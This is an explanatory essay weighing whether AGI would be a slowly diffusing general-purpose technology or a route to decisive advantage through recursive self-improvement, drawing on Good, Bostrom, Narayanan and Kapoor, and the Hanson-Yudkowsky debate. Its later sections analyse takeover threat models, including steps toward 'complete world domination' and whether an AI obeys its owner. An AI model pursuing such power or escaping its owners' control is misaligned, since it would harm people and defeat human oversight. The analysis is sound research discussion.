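# Whether AGI would be a general-purpose technology or a decisive weapon, and what recursive self-improvement changes

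## The terms of the dispute and where they come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about what kind of technology it would be. Some expect it to resemble electricity, which changed most of the economy over several decades and which rival countries all adopted. Others expect that AI able to do AI research would improve itself so quickly that its first owner would gain a lead nobody could close. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, describes the disagreement in economic terms. Rivals may invest and imitate until an early lead wears away, in which case the main uncertainty is how long that takes, or the leader may entrench itself permanently.

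The electricity view is also called "AI as normal technology", after a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. A "normal" technology can still be very disruptive. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) notes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that, in Narayanan and Kapoor's view, new technologies usually bring financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and arms races between attackers and defenders. They expect AI to do the same.

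### General-purpose technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave "general-purpose technology" its standard meaning in 1995. They defined it as a technology that most of the economy can use, that keeps improving, and that prompts complementary inventions in the industries that use it. Each industry has to work out its own complementary inventions, which accounts for much of the delay between the technology's arrival and its economic effects.

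The electrification of American factories is the usual example, and *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes it in detail. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and the whole network turned all day even when few machines were in use. Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with an electric motor in 1883. For years most of them replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and about 78 percent in 1929.

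Giving each group of machines its own electric motor typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but this saved little money directly because fuel made up only about half a percent to three percent of production costs. Redesigning the factory brought much larger gains. Once every machine had its own motor, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work and run cranes through the space where the shafts had hung. Factory owners often reported 20 or 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 percent a year afterwards. The gains were slow to arrive partly because a working steam-era plant was rarely worth scrapping just to get the new layout.

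Economists call this process "diffusion", a word that can mean either a technology's spread to users across an economy or its spread to rival developers, and the two are easily confused. Devine's figures show that factories took more than forty years to absorb the electric motor, but they don't show how long one country could have kept the motor from another. The analogy is also limited because electric motors did not do the work of inventing better electric motors, and this limit matters more to people who reject the analogy.

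### What counts as AGI

The choice of definition for AGI can settle part of the argument in advance. Among the economists' definitions Sytsma collects, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh define AGI as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can perform, while Pascual Restrepo describes it as letting the economy complete all relevant work with computing systems. Under either definition, much of the slow adjustment has to be over before anyone can say that AGI exists, since "all tasks" includes laying pipes and nursing patients. If AGI only has to do cognitive work, a company could run it in a data centre while factories and hospitals carried on much as before. Two people who expect the same events could therefore disagree about whether AGI will transform the economy quickly.

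An AI could improve itself without meeting any of these definitions. If it were excellent at designing and training AI models but mediocre at law or medicine, it could still speed up its own development. AGI and automated AI research therefore need not arrive at the same time, and the argument about runaway progress depends on when the research is automated.

### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good made that argument in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows:

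1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later retellings often leave out this condition.

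*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) explains the step from 2 to 3. People designed the first machine that surpasses them. That machine is better than people at designing machines, so it can design one better than any that people can design, including itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers restates the argument with three premises: there will be AI at human level, then AI beyond the most intelligent human, then AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers allows decades for each of the later steps, so his version does not require a sudden change.

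As a matter of logic, the argument establishes that machines could go on improving machines, but how fast they would do so is an empirical question. A series of machines that score 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on improves forever and never reaches 2. An explosion also requires that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent machines. Chalmers regarded this assumption as the most promising place to resist the argument. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2022), resists it there, arguing that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. Good offered little on the point beyond a guess that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one.

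### Help, full automation and acceleration

"Recursive self-improvement" now covers several situations that Good had no reason to separate. In the mildest, AI writes code and runs experiments while people choose the problems and judge the results. In a stronger version, AI does all of the research. In *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic uses the term only for this case, defining it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The strongest claim is that each round of progress arrives sooner than the one before, and only this deserves the name "intelligence explosion".

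Full automation does not guarantee acceleration. Suppose the AI systems doing the research need two years to double their own working speed. If the next doubling takes the same amount of work, they finish it in one year, and the one after that in six months. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed would in theory be infinite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, published a shrinking series like this in 1996, and Chalmers notes that physical limits would stop it at some point. Now suppose each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, because the easy discoveries come first. Then every doubling takes two years and the pace is steady. If each takes three times as much work as the last, the intervals lengthen to three years and then four and a half. Researchers measure this by the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative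 research effort doubles.

AI could speed up research substantially before it takes over all of it. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, criticised a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 for missing this possibility. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest pace developers sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged in November that the company had already crossed it. However, the pace could double once and then stay constant. Cotra also wrote that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but this holds only if the acceleration compounds.

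### What AI progress consists of, and how researchers measure it

Developers improve models by using more computation in training, finding better algorithms and gathering better data. "Effective compute" combines the first two by multiplying the amount of training computation by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company trains a model with four times the computation, and its new algorithm needs only a third as much computation for the same result, effective compute rises twelvefold. Better data is harder to classify, but analysts often count it as a gain in efficiency because it also lowers the computation needed for a given result.

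The distinction between better algorithms and more computation matters because automated researchers could start work on algorithms immediately, whereas more computation requires more chips, power stations and buildings. In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms alone drive progress, on a fixed stock of chips. This would be the fastest kind of intelligence explosion and the hardest for outsiders to see coming, because nobody would have to build anything.

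While effective compute measures the inputs to a model, the most widely quoted measure of its capabilities is the time horizon, which METR researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI models on the same tasks. They then estimated the task length, measured by how long it takes the experts, at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours two years later. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons for an 80 percent success rate, which are shorter because they require more reliability.

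A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours. The model may finish them far sooner, or fail. The figure also applies only to the kind of task tested. METR (2026) warned in January that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and estimated one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Error bars ran to a factor of about two in each direction. The unevenness across tasks gives both sides of the dispute some support. AI has advanced furthest in software and research tasks, which a self-improvement loop would rely on, and lags in much of what the rest of the economy does.

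The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number, so that researchers can compare models released years apart even after the older tests have become too easy. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different tests. Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and the model's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))). When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, released a little over a year later, at 150.

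Epoch AI calls an ECI value by itself "an abstract number". The same rise in ECI corresponds to different gains on different tests. A rise from 140 to 150 increases a model's expected score from 25 to 72 percent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, but only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, proposes using the index to detect acceleration in AI progress, among other things. This use assumes that a point near the top of the scale stands for as much improvement as a point near the bottom. The essay *General capability* objects that the modelling assumptions decide the size of these intervals, as they do with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not the same increment as the step from 85 to 100. An upward bend in the ECI line is some evidence that models are improving faster. It is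 weaker evidence about how much faster, and it cannot identify the cause, since a burst of spending on chips could produce the same bend as automated research.

### Two questions that need separate answers

The dispute involves two claims that people on both sides tend to treat as one. The first, about research, is that the self-improvement loop accelerates. The second, about competition, is that one actor ends up with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Thompson, for instance, combines them in summarizing the superintelligence view, in which a country that crosses the self-improvement threshold first might gain a durable advantage in global power. Either claim could be true without the other, so there are four possible outcomes.

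| | One actor gains decisive power | No actor gains decisive power |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-improvement runs away** | The leader's loop pulls ahead before rivals can start or copy it, and the leader turns the lead into power. | Several developers run loops at nearly the same time, or slow physical and political processes limit what a lead is good for. |
| **Self-improvement does not run away** | The leader reinvests its earnings, data and chips for years, until rivals cannot catch up. | AI spreads as electricity did, and early leads fade. |

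Most of the public argument is between the top left and the bottom right. The bottom left gets less attention, but Sytsma's model of two competing economies readily produces it. A leader that deploys AI systems widely learns from their use, improves them and deploys them more widely, while the income pays for more hardware. Under some assumptions, these loops widen a modest lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Sytsma calls this a decisive economic advantage, and it doesn't require any AI to improve itself. Under other assumptions, technology spreads to the follower and closes the gap.

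The top right is more contentious. Sytsma finds that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for dominance, but the model has only two blocs, one of which is already ahead and can deploy AGI reliably. Anthropic takes the prospect of full recursive self-improvement seriously, but expects that it would not by itself immediately change industrial production. More intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring an election forward. Close competition could also prevent anyone from gaining a decisive lead, but how close it would have to be depends on how fast the self-improvement loop runs. If a rival stays three months behind while progress accelerates, the gap in capability grows, because the leader gets more done in each three months than in the last.

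## The case that advanced AI is a general-purpose technology

Narayanan and Kapoor stated the electricity view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They present the view as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They argue that today's AI is a tool and that people can and should remain in control of it. They predict that its large economic and social effects will take decades to arrive. They expect people and organisations to remain in charge even when AI is far more advanced, and a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling it. They think that keeping control will require neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough. They call this future their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

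The argument does not depend on AI progress stalling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reduce the thesis to a claim about cause and effect. They argue that AI helps or harms people when somebody deploys it, and that a long chain of steps separates an advance in the laboratory from deployment. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. They wrote that a weak model is no evidence for their view, just as a breakthrough would be no evidence against it. This makes the view hard to test with the measures AI researchers usually watch, such as benchmark scores and time horizons, because these measure what models can do rather than what people do with them.

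### From invention to adoption

The original essay treats the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products as separate stages. A contributor to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A new version of a large language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool. Narayanan's World Bank talk on the essay splits the last stage in two, because individuals can start using a tool long before their organisations adapt to it. For each stage, the talk lists what slows it and what evidence would show progress.

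| Stage | Example | What slows it | Evidence of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Unreliable models, the last stretch of engineering, the need to learn from real use | Studies of how much the product helps its users |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Learning curves, safety | Surveys |
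| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Economic indicators |

Slow adoption can also hold back the products themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, the driving produced better data, and the data improved the software. But safety limited how much each round could expand on the one before, and the process took more than two decades. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answer that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Cars took decades, they argue, because AI needed far more data than a person does, and they see no reason that should remain true. If they are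 right, the slow progress of self-driving cars reflects a weakness of past AI more than a lasting limit on how fast AI can learn. Showing a regulator that a car is safe would still take time, however quickly the car had learned.

The evidence of slow adoption is strongest where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. Epic, a health-records company, sold a more complex tool for predicting sepsis. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

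Alexander and his colleagues think these examples belong to an earlier kind of AI. A hospital had to buy the sepsis tool, install it and train its staff, but a doctor can consult a chatbot without asking anyone. They cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argue that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". Much of what surveys count as medical use is transcribing notes. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023.

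Both sides can be right about medicine, since light use of a technology can spread in months while the reorganisation takes years. Factory owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts had adopted electricity, though most of the gain was still to come. The gap between adoption and reorganisation can be wide, as in radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Narayanan cites projections that the profession will grow for decades, and doubts that this is because radiologists still beat AI at some task.

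### Diffusion as a source of national power

A slow-spreading technology could still give one country an advantage over another. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor name as an influence, argues that a country gains most by spreading a general-purpose technology through more industries than its rivals do. The standard account in his field, by contrast, is that a great power rises by dominating the most important new industry of its day and taking the profits while it holds a monopoly. The gains Ding describes come late, and they require many engineers with the ordinary skills to adapt the technology to particular trades, whom a few brilliant laboratories cannot replace.

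Ding tests the two accounts against three industrial revolutions:

- Britain pulled ahead in the first. The standard account credits its cotton industry, while Ding credits the spread of iron machinery through many trades. France had excellent elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and repair the machines.
- Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, yet it was the United States that overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding traces this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread across American manufacturing with the help of a broad system of engineering education.
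- Japan took large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and memory chips in the late twentieth century, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It did not. Ding's explanation is that computers spread further through the American economy, where more people had training in software and computer engineering.

Applied to AI, the theory implies that a country could build AGI first and still lose ground to a rival that used similar systems in more hospitals, factories and offices. A government that believed this would worry less about which laboratory was currently ahead. Narayanan similarly advised the World Bank audience to promote diffusion over innovation and to invest in things that automation makes more valuable, such as worker training, open data and energy infrastructure.

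Ding studied only three cases, chosen to explain economic leadership over several decades. In all three, rivals could obtain the technology, so they differed in how well they used it. None of the technologies automated the research that improved it. The cases are therefore good evidence against the idea that inventing a technology first is enough for economic leadership. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if the first owner of an advanced AI used it as a weapon or to invent faster than everyone else.

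### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the premise of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, that intelligence is the quantity that matters. They argue that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to rank different species on a single scale, and that the relevant quantity for judging AI's effects is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In a summary quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they say that splitting intelligence into "capability and power" lets them rebut the claim that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous.

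Narayanan and Kapoor argue from history that people owe their power much more to mastering tools than to their biology. They see AI as another tool, so an improvement in AI often increases what people can do. The fair comparison is therefore between an AI working alone and trained people who also have AI. They think the AI alone would have little room to pull ahead in most work. In medical research, for example, performance is limited by what anyone yet knows. Chess is an exception because raw computation gives a machine a decisive advantage.

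They made two testable predictions. AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that chance limits how well anyone can forecast an election, and that good human teams are already close to that limit.

The AI Futures Project accepts that such a limit exists but sees no reason for it to lie at the human level. In the 1980s, someone might have thought that professional pundits forecast as well as anyone could. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters" who did better, and later methods of combining many forecasts did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never took human ability to be fixed, and that better data and training, perhaps with AI's help, will improve it further.

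*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay on the Substack newsletter oliviahelens, points out that this answer makes the claim safer but less informative. If every gain in AI also counts as a gain for "people with AI", then people can never fall behind, by definition. The essay's example is again chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov championed teams of a human and a computer, which for some years could beat the best computer alone. By about 2013, the human no longer added anything. A better test for any kind of work is whether the AI does worse without the person.

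The same essay argues that both predictions are already failing. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models forecast better than the median member of the public and were about 20 percent short of superforecasters, with parity projected for mid-2027. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, won most one-on-one debates against people. Neither result contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor, whose predictions were about trained teams and about persuading people to harm themselves. But the forecasting gap is small enough that their forecasting prediction may soon be tested directly.

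The distinction between intelligence and power would still be useful if both predictions failed. The most intelligent people are rarely the most powerful, and a laboratory with a brilliant AI would still need chips, factories and permission. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that powerful people hire intelligent ones, and that an AI could hire people too. On this view, intelligence is a necessary ingredient of power that can buy or attract the other ingredients. How quickly it could do so is an open question, and the answer matters more for a decisive lead than the definition of intelligence does.

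### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare society for powerful AI that many people will have. They call this resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which means restricting who can build or obtain the technology. The Austin ML Journal Club (2025) lists four kinds of resilience policy from their essay. One kind protects democratic institutions and civil society. Another builds the technical and government capacity that any defence would need. A third would help however AI turns out, and the fourth makes sense only if AI stays under human control.

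Kapoor and Narayanan defended this policy in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to Derek Thompson. Thompson had agreed that AI would affect jobs slowly, but thought its unpredictable new abilities were dangerous enough to justify barring companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this with the control of nuclear weapons, which was enormously costly and worked to some degree because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no comparable bottleneck for AI, because the core techniques are widely known and, by their estimate, states can match the most advanced models within months. Export controls on chips and limits on releasing models might therefore gain defenders only a few months. To gain more, a government would have to license models, restrict those that anyone can download and perhaps control the movement of researchers.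 A single discovery that made training cheaper could then make all these controls ineffective.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw their precedents mostly from computing. American officials once treated encryption software as an arms export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government later gave up most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Automated tools have for years been better than unaided people at finding software flaws. They are free to download, and defenders have made good use of them. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan would target the steps an attacker must take after getting the information, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

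Kapoor and Narayanan also concede in the reply that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow organisational change, the part of their case that persuades most readers, therefore gives no protection against misuse. If anything, it makes matters worse, because the hospital or power company under attack does have to go through that process. Safety then depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on whether governments pay for the defences. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government has a poor record here, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended. Their preferred policy requires many institutions to perform better than they have so far.

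The estimate that rivals catch up within months also bears on whether one country could monopolize AGI. But it applies to present conditions, in which people do much of the research. A lag of a few months would matter more if progress accelerated.

### What self-improvement would change

Narayanan and Kapoor spent little of their April 2025 essay on recursive self-improvement. They wrote that their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the effects come from deployment. They also doubted that methods would improve so fast, because AI researchers tend to crowd around fashionable ideas and for decades neglected the neural networks that today's systems depend on. They predicted that research would be automated gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement arrives. Alexander and his colleagues called this their key disagreement with the essay, but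 noted that their own model has no such moment either, since its curve is smooth, though it becomes extremely steep.

By September 2025 the two Princeton researchers had explained why they neglected recursive self-improvement. They wrote in the guide that it would not lead to superintelligence, because an AI cannot remove external obstacles by improving its own design. They also doubted that anyone would necessarily know when AGI had arrived, even afterwards. But in a footnote they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if someone achieved recursive self-improvement.

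Recursive self-improvement, which had been a footnote, became part of the main argument in July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan said that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. In a part of the talk titled "Why I'm not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement", he argued that people should take it seriously, but that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

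The July condition is a substantial concession. The framework covered self-improvement in 2025, but in 2026 Narayanan treats it as a possible exception. The position has always rested on both a historical and a causal argument. The historical argument is that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to change the economy, so AI probably will too. An AI that improves itself may not fit that pattern, as Narayanan now allows. The causal argument, which he has not withdrawn, is that people, organisations and laws limit what a technology can change. If self-improvement did arrive, the case would rest on those limits alone, and its defenders would have to show that far more capable AI could not get around them.

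The claim about laboratory milestones is also limited to employment, which changes slowly and could hold steady for years while one company's research pulled far ahead of its rivals'. AI might also alter the balance of power between two countries without putting anyone out of work.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The first item on its agenda is measuring progress towards self-improvement. The three researchers suspect the usual tests are misleading, because most set tasks with easily verified answers, and AI has improved much faster on such tasks than on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that advanced AI agents wrote.

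This is useful evidence against the claim that AI can already replace a research scientist, but a self-improvement loop may not require that ability. Much of the work of improving AI has a checkable result, such as a program that runs faster or a model that scores higher after the same amount of training. A company might make a lot of progress on that kind of work before it needed an AI that could write a publishable paper. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trials with newer models, and a series of accepted papers would be hard to reconcile with their current view. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor treated the question as a side issue, so the decision to measure it is a change.

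### Whether AI could do the work of adoption

All versions of the thesis assume that adoption remains mostly human work. Engineers took decades to discover how to lay out a factory around electric motors, but AI could help with its own adoption. It can write the software that connects it to a company's records, train the staff and propose a new way to organise the office. Alexander and his colleagues argue that because AI is general and in some ways similar to a person, fitting it into a workplace is close to trivial, much as a lawyer needs no new system to consult a paralegal. They also expect superintelligent AI to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape.

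Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the remaining delays mostly have other causes. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks, because modernising it requires many parties to agree. They also report in their guide that the steps AI speeds up are seldom a workflow's bottleneck, because earlier software had already sped up those same steps. In law, faster work on one side of a dispute may only oblige the other side to do more. At Anthropic, human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

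The example can support either side, because a company can automate code review next. Capable AI could relieve obstacles caused by a shortage of skilled labour, such as a lack of people to redesign a workflow or prepare an application to a regulator. It could not remove the need to wait when doctors must see whether a drug causes harm after five years. AI might help to persuade a legislature or a union to consent to a change, but they could still refuse. New companies could also avoid some of the delay by organising themselves around AI from the start, as the owners of new factories could with electric motors.

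Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan no longer treat the obstacles as fixed. They criticise people who observe that clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs but don't ask how trials could be made faster. Their "missing quadrant" is people who take both AI's potential and these bottlenecks seriously. If reform succeeds, perhaps with AI's help, the original prediction of decades could prove too long.

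Adoption across the whole economy may also be the wrong thing to watch. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, only AI companies, the government and the military need to adopt AI quickly. The companies already use their own models, face little regulation and are unusually good at using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their 2025 essay, saying it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis of its own. Their case that AI will change the economy slowly is well supported by history, but it is not a full argument against AI as a decisive weapon.

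## The case that self-improving AI would give a decisive lead

The slow spread of AI through hospitals and offices matters less to this argument, because most of it takes place inside a single AI developer. It has five steps:

1. One developer automates AI research before its rivals do. This assumes that a single company or country can clear the remaining obstacles alone, and that nobody else clears them in the same few weeks.
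2. The developer's progress speeds up. This assumes that the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of new discoveries, and that a shortage of chips for experiments does not hold it back.
3. The gap in capability widens. This assumes that rivals cannot steal, buy or rediscover the leader's advances as fast as the leader makes them.
4. The leader turns the gap into economic, scientific or military power. This assumes that intelligence is what such power mostly lacks, as opposed to factories, time or other people's consent, and that the AI does what its owner wants.
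5. The leader uses that power to stop others catching up. This assumes that the leader is willing to do so, that rivals don't act first, and that the effect lasts.

I. J. Good's argument that machines could design better machines supports only the second of the five steps. If each step had a 70 percent chance and the steps were independent, the conclusion would have about a 17 percent chance. But they aren't independent, and much depends on how fast the second step goes. If progress became fast enough, rivals would have little time to copy anything, and the leader might work out how to use its lead before anyone could respond.

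### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The argument's usual terms come from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, 2016) quotes his definition of a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough for a project to achieve "complete world domination". The term describes an ability, so a project could have one and decline to use it, or try to use it and fail. If it succeeded, the result would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with one decision-maker at the top.

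Bostrom reasons that an AI's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it. At first, people supply most of the effort. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next. If the difficulty stayed constant, growth would then be exponential.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book, describes his three speeds at which human-level AI could become superintelligent. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In a fast takeoff, a lead of a few months would probably be decisive, because the leader would finish before the runner-up began. Bostrom thought the leader might also gain a decisive advantage in a slower takeoff, though less reliably.

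Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, raised the difficulty that most of the improvement in the leading system before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would account for only a modest share of the world's output. With a 1,000-fold increase, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant replied that the team could steal what it needed, or overpower a few armies, without outproducing everybody. Christiano thought it more likely that a government would seize the assets of a firm that had become so dominant.

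As an exception, Christiano allowed that a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else. This would have to happen quickly and surprise other people. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) puts annual investment in AI at hundreds of billions of dollars, so a leading developer would now need to multiply its share of resources by much less than in 2014. But a project of that size can hardly surprise anyone, so Christiano's exception has become less likely.

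### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued about most of this in 2008, in blog posts that they later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden rise in ability through self-improvement. Yudkowsky expected that an AI built by one small project could get ahead of the rest of the world once it passed a certain level of ability. Hanson expected the gains to accumulate across many developers, who would copy one another and trade.

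Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It finds a set of tools that are useful for improving each other, keeps every improvement to itself, and emerges only when it can take over most industries. Few investors would believe such a plan. The closest real case Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson attributed this to the thousands of small insights that a good tool needs, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

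Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had improved too small a part of the work. If a tool accounts for 5 percent of a team's performance, making it 50 percent better improves the team by 2.5 percent, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half of the team's performance, the same step improves the team by 25 percent. Engelbart could make copying and pasting easier but could not alter the brains that decided what to write, whereas an AI could improve its own reasoning. Yudkowsky applied the same arithmetic to whether a group can advance in isolation. A group that produces only 1 percent of the advances it uses gains half a percent from becoming 50 percent more productive. The reply is a good one, but it commits Yudkowsky to the demanding condition that a project must produce most of its own progress before it can pull far ahead of everyone else.

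They also disagreed about what feedback loops normally do. Hanson observed that economies contain dozens of them. A larger population produces more inventors, and cheaper transport lets factories serve bigger markets, which makes larger factories worthwhile. Together these loops usually produce steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone can produce a curve that goes to infinity by picking two factors that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns. A real explosion needs a loop much stronger than everything that dampens it.

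Yudkowsky answered that human brains had produced all of this growth and had stayed the same while doing so. Giving chip designers a computer twice as fast helps them a little, but making the designers think twice as fast would help far more. He saw no sign of sharply diminishing returns up to the human level, because evolution had not needed exponentially more time for each step towards it. He also thought the obvious flaws in human thinking suggested room for improvement beyond that level. Hanson did not accept this last inference, because noticing that a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't mean that you could build a better car. He also preferred theories that economists had tested for decades to a new one that nobody had tested. Yudkowsky objected that those tests covered only economies run by people.

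This dispute rested on a disagreement about what makes a mind capable. Hanson thought it was mostly content, meaning the many things a mind knows and can do. He compared minds to cities: New York has a poor layout, but few people would move to a better-planned city that had nothing in it. Because content builds up gradually, he saw little chance for any single project to leap ahead. Yudkowsky put more weight on architecture, the basic design. Chimpanzee brains have mostly the same areas as human brains, so a fairly small difference in design seems to have had enormous effects. There might also be master tricks for acquiring content faster, as the scientific method was. Hanson suspected that social instincts explained more of the difference between chimpanzees and people. He also did not think an AI could take over the world even if twenty deep insights each doubled its effectiveness, making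 it about a million times more effective.

Whether developers could share their gains mattered just as much. Yudkowsky expected AIs with different designs to have trouble exchanging what they had learned, so each would find it easier to improve alone. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out incompatible and then converge on standards, as cars did. A developer who works alone needs a huge advantage to make up for missing everyone else's improvements.

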